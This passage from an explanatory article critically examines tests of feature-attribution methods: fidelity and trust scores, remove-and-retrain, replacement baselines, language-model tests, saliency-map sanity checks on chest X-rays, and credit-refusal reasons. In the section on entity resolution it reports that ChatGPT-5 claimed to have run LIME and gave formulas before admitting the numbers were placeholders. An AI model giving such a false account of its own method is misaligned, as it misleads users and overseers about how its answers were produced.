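By this formula, a score of 1 means that the prediction did not change, so lower scores are better. If a probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the removal, $F_k$ is 0.22. If the explainer listed three features that the model does not use, $F_k$ is 1. The paper's text gives the opposite interpretation, that a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features "noticeably shifts the prediction", but the published numbers follow the formula. For the random forest with SHAP, $F_k$ falls from 0.858 with 3 features removed to 0.757 with 82 removed, as expected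 if removing more features changes the prediction more.

Subtracting each score from 1 gives the average shift in the prediction, which is easier to read:

| Model and explainer | Shift, 3 features removed | Shift, 82 features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 14.2% | 24.3% |
| Random forest, LIME | 12.5% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| XGBoost, LIME | 37.8% | 38.0% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 16.1% | 26.5% |
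| Neural network, LIME | 1.6% | 26.6% |

The last column hardly depends on the explainer, because any two lists of 82 features out of 83 are nearly the same. It shows how the model responds to an almost entirely average record, so comparing fidelity between models mostly compares the models themselves. Within one model, the useful figure is the share of the full shift that the first few features produce. For the neural network, SHAP's top three produced about 60 per cent of it and LIME's about 6 per cent. Ralinirina and colleagues read LIME's score of 0.984 as evidence that its top three features were "genuinely important" to the network, but under their formula that score indicates that removing those features hardly changed the prediction.

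### Why XGBoost scored 0.62 at every step

XGBoost's fidelity was about 0.62 for both explainers, whether 3 or 82 features were removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They argue that if the model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts the prediction by about the same fraction whichever features are removed, so the test cannot separate good explanations from bad ones.

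Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the score of 0.62. As the paper notes, a model so confident that removals barely affect it would score near 1, whereas these predictions moved by 38 per cent on average. A correct explanation of a very simple model would also produce the flat line. If XGBoost decided each case from one or two features, and both explainers put those in the top three, the first removal would cause the whole shift and the other 79 would add nothing. With confident outputs, 0.62 could then mean that the prediction collapsed for about 38 per cent of the records and stayed the same for the rest, because the average record happens to fall in their class.

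Removing three random features, or the three at the bottom of the list, would help distinguish between these possibilities. If the score stayed at 0.62, the test result would not depend on which features were removed. If it rose to about 1, the lower score would be due to removing the top three in particular. The audit has no such control, so its flat line could be due to the explanations, the model or the test.

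### Half robustness and half fidelity

The audit then combines two properties in a Trust Score, $T=0.5R+0.5F$, where $F$ is the average fidelity and $R$ is robustness. To measure robustness, Ralinirina and colleagues add a little random noise to the record ten times, explain each copy, and subtract the average difference between the explanations from 1. (They measure the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how two explanations divide up the total importance.)

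$F$ is high when the listed features don't matter, and replacing it with $1-F$ changes the conclusions. For the neural network, LIME beat SHAP by 0.812 to 0.729, but with $1-F$, SHAP would win by 0.465 to 0.427. The paper also reports that regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely, raised the Trust Score for all six pairs of model and explainer. With $1-F$, three of the six scores fall by between 0.02 and 0.06 and the other three hardly change.

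An explainer could even get a perfect Trust Score at small $k$ by selecting the same features every time, even if the model ignores them all. Something similar happened with XGBoost, where SHAP returned zero for every feature on some records. The researchers added $10^{-10}$ to each value to keep the calculation from failing, which turned each all-zero explanation into one that gives all 83 features equal importance. Any two such explanations agree perfectly, so SHAP's robustness of 0.978 on XGBoost, the highest in the audit, partly reflects empty explanations.

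Ralinirina and colleagues call the zeros a genuine finding and attribute them to the model's near certainty. However, completeness implies that the prediction equals the average prediction when all Shapley values are zero. This is plausible for the probability of the mildest class, which contains only 3 of the 253 records, but not for a confident prediction that differs from the average. The paper doesn't specify which class's probability it explains.

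### Inputs the model has never seen

Replacing 82 features with their means produces a record unlike any real region, so the model's prediction for it may reveal little about how the model handles real ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, was right on 76.68 per cent of photographs from the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such pictures.

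A steep deletion curve can therefore come from strange inputs rather than from a good explanation. Their remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from random starting weights on each altered dataset.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels.

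A larger fall in accuracy means the attribution was better at finding the informative pixels. On three image collections, the basic methods did no better than random selection, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Only two kinds of method clearly beat random selection. Both compute attributions for 15 slightly noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squares of these attributions and the other takes their variance. Averaging the same attributions without squaring them did worse than using a single attribution.

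### Retraining tests the data as much as the model

ROAR solves the problem of strange inputs by testing new models, but these may not rely on the same features as the old one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result therefore indicates whether a method finds the dataset's key features more than whether it describes a particular model.

The two lending models from the previous section show the difference. Model A used salary and ignored bank deposits, although the two features had a correlation of 0.98. Removing salary from the data and retraining would give a model that uses deposits and is almost as accurate. Salary would therefore look unimportant under ROAR, even though model A's prediction for the applicant depended on it more than on any other feature.

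An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They generated data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones on top. When they removed features in this order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they reached the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good. But all 16 features in their formula share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it out. Because that model depends on those 12 features, the ranking was partly right about the model, even though it described the data badly.

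ROAR therefore suits scientific questions about the data, while a refused applicant needs a test on the deployed model, despite the strange inputs.

Retraining doesn't remove every artefact either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR linked to how blurry the attribution maps are. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so deleting scattered pixels loses much less information than deleting a solid patch, whichever pixels the model relies on. Yeh and colleagues raise the same concern about removing random pixels and propose removing squares instead.

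### The winner changes with the replacement value

For a linear model, removing feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, where $w_i$ is its coefficient, $x_i$ its value and $r_i$ the replacement. For example, the model $2a+5b$ outputs 13 at $a=4$ and $b=1$. If the replacement is zero, removing $a$ lowers the output by 8 and removing $b$ lowers it by 5, so the best deletion order starts with $a$. If the replacements are the averages in the data, say 3.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, the reductions are 1 and 5, so the best order starts with $b$. Each order is correct for the replacement values used, just as Shapley values depend on the background data.

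In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using 11 replacements for the removed pixels, including zero, the average colour, two kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it. Across 14,000 explanations, the ranking by insertion score was much steadier.

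Insertion may be this stable because it mainly gives the best scores to whichever method most quickly makes the image resemble the training data. An insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels. Picard and colleagues found that on average 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, as measured in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a fix, but the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement.

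They also give a proof that replacing features with zero and replacing them with random noise favour different methods, even for linear models. They correctly show that the best order for zero follows each feature's coefficient times its value. For noise, they conclude that the best order starts with the largest coefficients. But the noise in their proof is always positive, so it raises the output most where the coefficient is largest, and a low deletion score requires starting with the smallest coefficients. The example with $a$ and $b$ shows that the broader claim still holds.

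Møller and colleagues found more stable rankings when they compared three methods on one image model, using noise, zero and blur as replacements. Their own method's score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466 depending on the replacement, but it always ranked first, followed by RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and then Integrated Gradients. The results are compatible because three methods with widely separated scores are less likely to change order than 15 with similar scores.

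A natural-looking replacement can make a correct explanation fail. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Picard and colleagues note that if an explanation correctly points to the snow and the tester uses a generative model to replace it, the model may fill the gap with more snow. The prediction then doesn't change, and the explanation fails the test. They propose constructing an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which removed more information while staying closer to familiar inputs. Every model needs its own such image, because one that is neutral for one network may not be neutral for another.

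### When either of two reasons is enough

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has debts above a limit, and an applicant meets both conditions. If either the missed payment or the debts are removed, the model still refuses the applicant because of the other. A test that removes one feature at a time would therefore measure no effect for either feature, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

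Suppose a person has two problems, and either one alone is enough to raise the model's output from 0 to 1. Shapley values computed against people who have neither problem give each one 0.5. This explanation scores poorly on infidelity when features are removed one at a time, because it implies that each removal will change the output by 0.5, but the output stays the same. An explanation that gives both features zero gets a perfect score on the same test.

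Sufficiency shows that each reason is enough on its own, because keeping only the missed payment or only the debts still produces a refusal. A longer deletion curve shows that both must be removed to reverse the decision. If a third feature, age, has no effect, removing the missed payment, then the debts, then age gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0. Removing age second gives 1, 1 and 0, a worse score. The insertion curve is 1, 1 and 1 for both orders, so it doesn't distinguish them. If the model instead refused only people with both problems, removing either one would reverse the decision, but keeping only one would not produce it. A tester therefore needs to measure the effects of both removing features and keeping only those features, and has to remove them in groups as well as one by one.

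ROAR also has difficulty when several features carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last of these features is removed, and they test several levels of removal because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal such a group.

### Methods trained on the test

Møller and colleagues used the test as a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, is a neural network that ranks pixels using the internal activity of an image classifier. During training it picks a random number $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels, replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise, and learns to keep the probability of the original class high. The insertion score is that probability averaged over all values of $k$.

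On 1,000 new photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the highest average difference between insertion and deletion scores, 0.494. The next best methods scored 0.455, 0.423 and 0.422. On VGG16, an older classifier, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

Ra-NEM's insertion score is not independent evidence of fidelity, because Ra-NEM was trained on that score and with the same kinds of replacement that the test used. Møller and colleagues openly assume that the score is exactly what users want from an explanation, which would make training on it sensible. Ra-NEM's other results help only partly. It needed to replace 16.8 per cent of an image to change ResNet-50's decision, compared with 24.2 per cent for RISE, but this is another removal test that replaces parts of the image with zeros. It also passed a check in which the classifier's weights are randomised, which shows that its maps depend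 on the classifier but not that they describe it correctly.

Even when a trained method really does score better, the training may not be the reason. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined DiffIG, a version of Integrated Gradients steered by a reward that DiffIG's developers had trained on their own insertion and deletion measure. With the steering switched off, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score. They also found that averaging Integrated Gradients over several images of random noise, with no generative model, ranked first among 15 methods on 7 of 9 measures. Six of their comparisons covered three datasets, each with two classifiers, so the result doesn't rest on one network.

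### Tests on language models

Deleting words from a sentence can leave something nobody would write. Some researchers therefore use soft tests, which blank out each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score. A word with a score of 0.9 is blanked out 90 per cent of the time in the test for comprehensiveness and kept 90 per cent of the time in the test for sufficiency. The tester then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word have changed.

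Huang and Chan found that this design favours explanations with high scores across the board. They applied it to film reviews and the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with these results for sufficiency, where higher is better:

| Explanation | Sufficiency score | Words kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 |
| Saliency | 0.087 | 21 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
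| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison because they left about four times as many words in the model's input as most of the others did. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better, and it also kept many words.

To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all the scores of an explanation to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every explanation keeps the same share of the text. Suppose three words have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Used as the probabilities of keeping each word, these scores keep half the words on average. If the target is 30 per cent, $\alpha=2.75$ changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which average 0.30, and leaves their order the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and take the area under the resulting curve.

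With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models Huang and Chan tested, Llama and Mistral. The methods did less well on comprehensiveness. Averaged over five datasets, three of the eight attribution methods scored below random on one model, and two did on the other. Most methods beat random only when the test kept more than half the words. People usually read an explanation for its top few words, but these tests found the least evidence that the ranking is meaningful there. Huang and Chan leave open whether the top words are in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. The control makes the methods comparable, but text with blanked-out words is still unlike natural text.

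Language models can also write their own explanations. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested these on a task with a clear answer, which was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B to make each decision and to score the importance of each field or word. They then removed the top 10 to 90 per cent of the features and plotted the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy in matching, against the share removed. A small area under that curve means that the decisions depended on the features the model had scored as important.

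The models' own explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32 across ten datasets. Two post-hoc methods, CERTA and the LIME-related LEMON (not the LEMON in the R-squared comparisons), scored below 0.1. The models' explanations also changed with the prompt. For Claude and Llama, lists produced by different prompts often had a rank correlation between 0 and 0.5.

Part of the post-hoc methods' advantage comes from the test's design, because they also work by altering features and checking whether the decision changes. The F1 score also ignores pairs that the model correctly rejects. If removing text mostly makes a model answer "no match", the test is a weak check on explanations of rejections. Even so, the models' descriptions of how they produced their explanations support the doubts about those explanations. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave formulas, but it admitted in several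 answers that the numbers were placeholders. Claude described a rule of thumb and denied having run LIME. Llama described a different method from one record to the next.

The post-hoc methods need many calls to the language model for each explanation, which is expensive. Teofili and colleagues therefore first ask the model itself to list the features that explain its prediction, using three prompts. They keep the features that appear most often and run the post-hoc method on those alone. These explanations were nearly as faithful as those of the full method. The saving is up to tenfold according to the abstract, but between tenfold and a hundredfold according to the results section.

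## Saliency maps for chest X-rays

A saliency map is a feature attribution with one number for each pixel, which software displays as colours over the image. If a network flags a chest X-ray for pneumonia, the map is supposed to show which parts of the X-ray led the network to flag it. Medical researchers also use saliency maps to find the abnormality itself, although the maps were not designed for that.

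In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran four tests on eight saliency methods. They used 10,675 X-rays with outlines of any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 X-rays with rectangles around any pneumonia. They trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on each dataset, and it reached an AUC of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia.

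### Eight methods and four tests

Most of the eight methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

- **Plain gradient** shows the gradient itself.
- **SmoothGrad** averages it over noisy copies of the image.
- **Integrated Gradients**, the path method from the previous section, also has a smoothed version that averages over noisy copies.
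- **Guided backpropagation** drops negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.
- **Grad-CAM** uses the last convolutional layer, a grid of about 10 by 10 cells here, and enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray.
- **Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps.
- **XRAI** divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients.

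The first test checks whether the map finds the abnormality better than a simple baseline. The second checks whether the map changes when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The third checks whether two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 produce maps that agree, and the fourth checks the same for InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. Each cell gives the result for pneumothorax, then for pneumonia.

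| Method | Finds abnormality | Reacts to random weights | Copies agree | Architectures agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Integrated Gradients | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
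| Guided backpropagation | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| XRAI | pass, pass | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass |

No method passed all four tests on either dataset, even with the easier of two sets of pass marks. The harder set came from networks trained specifically to locate the abnormality. XRAI was the only method to beat any of the harder marks, and it beat just one, for agreement between copies on pneumonia.

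### Finding the abnormality

The score for the first test is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. A map of random numbers gets a score roughly equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers, so high scores are easier to get for large rectangles than for small outlines.

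| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst map (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the baseline, a single picture used for every patient that is brightest where the abnormality most often appears. Although it contains no information about the individual patient or the network, only XRAI did significantly better than it. XRAI's scores for pneumothorax had a standard deviation of 0.240, larger than their mean, so its maps were useful for some patients and nearly useless for others.

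Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation if the aim is to find the abnormality. However, the outline that network produces would not explain the classifier's decision, because the two networks may rely on different parts of the image.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

The other three tests compare maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image processing. For two patches $a$ and $b$ at the same position in two maps, it is

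$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{k_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{k_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\times\frac{k_2+2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)}{k_2+\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the patches' means, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares patterns. The score for a whole map is the average over its patches.

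Suppose a patch has four pixels with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With the usual constants for values between 0 and 1, it gets these scores against other patches:

| Second patch | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Identical | 1 |
| Same pattern at half the strength | 0.64 |
| Same values in an unrelated arrangement (0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.01 |
| Same values in reverse order | −0.98 |

The half-strength patch gives the same pixel ranking, but its score is a third lower. Arun and colleagues set the pass mark for the third and fourth tests at 0.5, the midpoint between no similarity and a perfect match. That threshold does not correspond to any particular amount of agreement about which pixels matter.

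Two blank patches have an SSIM of 1. This probably helps explain why the outputs of two networks trained to outline pneumothorax had an SSIM of 0.976, since both networks leave most of an X-ray blank. For pneumothorax saliency maps from the two copies of InceptionV3, SSIM ranged from 0.176 with SmoothGrad to 0.643 with XRAI. As with other retrained models, low agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

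High agreement doesn't prove quality either. An edge detector traces outlines in a picture without using any network, so it would produce the same map for every network and pass the third and fourth tests perfectly. Only the second test would detect the problem.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The second test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that looks the same afterwards cannot show what the network learned.

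1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer down to the input, comparing each new map with the original.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

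Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a blank image by an average gradient. Randomizing the model's weights changes the gradient but not the pixel, so the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero with signs included.

A companion test uses the same training procedure but shuffles the labels. The network can then only memorise its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence for such a network's prediction. If a map for a medical scan stayed the same when the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

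Arun and colleagues needed a pass mark for this test. They took 50 random pairs of maps for different X-rays and averaged their SSIM. To pass, a map from the fully random network had to differ from the original map at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays typically differ. These are some of the results for pneumothorax:

| Method | SSIM with random weights | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
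| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | below 0.627 | pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | below 0.435 | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | below 0.359 | pass |
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | below 0.239 | fail |
| XRAI | 0.814 | below 0.631 | fail |

The plain gradient changed the most but still failed, because its maps for different X-rays were even less alike. Grad-CAM passed by 0.005. If the published spread of 0.106 is the standard deviation between pairs, the pass mark has a standard error of about 0.015, three times that margin. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are better described as borderline. Guided backpropagation also stayed above its pass mark until the last layer was random.

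XRAI's failure is clearer because its maps for pneumothorax were more similar between a trained and a random network (0.814) than between two trained networks (0.643). One likely reason is that XRAI takes its regions from the image, so their outlines don't depend on the network's weights.

Passing the randomisation checks does not show that training made the maps useful. Guided backpropagation passed on pneumonia, but its maps for the trained network located the pneumonia no better than its maps for the random one. With SmoothGrad, the random network's maps located it better. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

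### Reasons a good map can fail

Because of the task, a faithful map may stay the same when a network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one, so it passed the sanity check. They gave example images rather than similarity scores. These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not how often it does.

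The order in which layers are randomised also matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that starting at the top layer preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the intact lower layers are insensitive to part of an image, no higher layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should keep that part dark. In one network with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged, the outputs before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated, so the maps should have stayed similar.

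Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate weaker ones, regardless of the weights above them. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit through random weights, and every signal in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. When the first group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the second group's total is larger at most about 3 per cent of the time.

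### Reasons a bad map can pass

Binder and colleagues also proved that, if the expected covariance between two maps cannot be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when that covariance is zero. A method would therefore do better on the test if it added random noise to its maps. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may explain why gradient methods do well.

Removal tests support this suspicion. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured the drop in the prediction. Guided backpropagation clearly beat three gradient methods, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. The removal test has problems with unfamiliar inputs, but it examines the trained network that people will use. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map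 at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

Other similarity measures have different weaknesses. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier with built-in maps, reports that these maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, but the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine is high because every value is positive and the maps are smooth. Even two uncorrelated maps have a cosine of about 0.96 if their values vary by 20 per cent around the same mean. Some researchers have stopped using SSIM for this test. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, reports a rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions instead.

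### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents Smooth MPRT, a variant of the model parameter randomisation test. It averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which reduces the effect of noise in them. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so no lower layers stay intact while higher ones are randomised.

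Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map for a completely random network. A random network's outputs are less certain, so a faithful map should become less orderly and the score should be positive.

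With the smooth version, gradient methods lost part of their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. With the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods that had beaten it in the original test. Every method's explanations changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

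The revised tests are only modestly more reliable than the original. Hedström and colleagues checked whether scores stayed steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The efficient version scored 0.55 to 0.74 across 16 settings, and the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69. A map of random numbers sometimes did not rank last. The entropy also does not depend on where the values are. If randomisation moved the highlighted area from the left lung to the right without altering its values, the efficient score would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely.

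### Agreement with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps from seven methods with radiologists' markings of ten common conditions in chest X-rays. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists. The researchers concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

CheXlocalize, a collection of radiologists' markings on chest X-rays, is still in use. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch, uses it to evaluate saliency maps with two measures. The hit rate is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the marked region. Intersection over union is the Jaccard index applied to pixels. If a map highlights 400 pixels, a radiologist marks 600 and 300 are in both, the two regions cover 700 pixels in total, so the intersection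 over union is 300/700, or 0.43.

These scores measure how plausible a map looks to an expert, which depends on the network as well as the map. Suppose a network has learned to associate one hospital's metal marker in the corner of an X-ray with sicker patients. A faithful map would highlight the marker and have zero overlap with the radiologist's outline. A map that highlighted the lung would score higher but would not reveal this serious fault in the network.

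Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their first test. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a visible tube is strong evidence of one, but much of the tube may lie outside the marked region. A network could also use signs that a portable machine took the X-ray, which suggests that the patient is in hospital. A map that correctly showed the network using either sign would lose points. The test can also reward a map that contains no information about the network. The average of all marked regions, which doesn't use the network at all, scored higher than most of the methods.

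Agreement with experts also tends to rise with the quality of the network. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma, found that maps for diseased eyes matched medical criteria on the researchers' own images. The networks were less accurate on images from other sources, and the maps no longer matched the criteria. The networks may have relied on the wrong areas of those images, in which case the less plausible maps were faithful. Low agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the map or the network is wrong.

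### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A newer study of cancer slides, published in *Diagnostics*, measured plausibility and fidelity separately. It applied LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++ to three networks trained on PatchCamelyon, a set of 220,026 image patches from lymph nodes. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ agreed best with pathologists' annotations, with an intersection over union of 0.52, while SHAP did best on a removal test, with a score of 0.61. The two scores are on different scales, so only the rankings are comparable.

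The study also found a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and how well its explanations matched the pathologists'. This fits the glaucoma results, but the study used only three networks, so the correlation is based on very few levels of accuracy. A single benchmark with four methods can't establish Yesil Science's conclusion that developers cannot have both plausibility and faithfulness in one tool. If a network relies on the same cells as a pathologist, one map can be both plausible and faithful.

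In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on three kinds of network, using ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets. The methods' rankings varied significantly with the network's architecture and training task. A hospital therefore can't assume that the method that ranked highest on another network will rank highest on its own. The researchers left out both chest X-ray collections they considered, one because its classes were very unbalanced and the other because the scores varied too much.

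Three-dimensional scans are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The maps explained a different network from the one the paper proposed, and we can't tell from the ratings whether a map was poor or the network had used other evidence.

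In pathology, researchers use heatmaps to validate models and to look for new signs of disease in tissue. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, write that the validity of these heatmaps "has barely been investigated". Agreement with experts is an especially unsuitable test when researchers are looking for new signs, because a new sign would not match what experts already mark.

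### Whether maps help clinicians catch errors

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested visual explanations on 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. Each participant looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans under three conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

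When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A clinician who is right 70 per cent of the time unaided would then be right about 81 per cent of the time. Participants also rated annotated advice as more useful than predictions alone, but they did not read the scans significantly faster.

The 1.84 figure combines the benefit of correct advice with the benefit of the annotations. It also covers only cases where the AI was right, so it is not evidence that annotations helped clinicians catch the AI's errors. Testing that would require comparing how often clinicians rejected wrong advice with and without annotations. In this trial, ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice, so annotations that only made the AI more persuasive could have improved the average result.

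Earlier evidence is less favourable. Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic eye disease in which saliency maps helped doctors no more than the prediction alone. In another study they cite, eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps were almost unchanged when the network's weights were random.

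## Reasons given to people refused credit

People refused credit may want to find an error in their file, dispute the decision or learn what would get their next application accepted. A list of important features helps them find errors because it shows which entries counted most. But even a list that is the same on every run and passes a removal test may not show whether a higher or lower value for a feature would have helped.

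### What US law requires

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application has to give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

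In its official interpretation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

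The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 75:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
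|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 45 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
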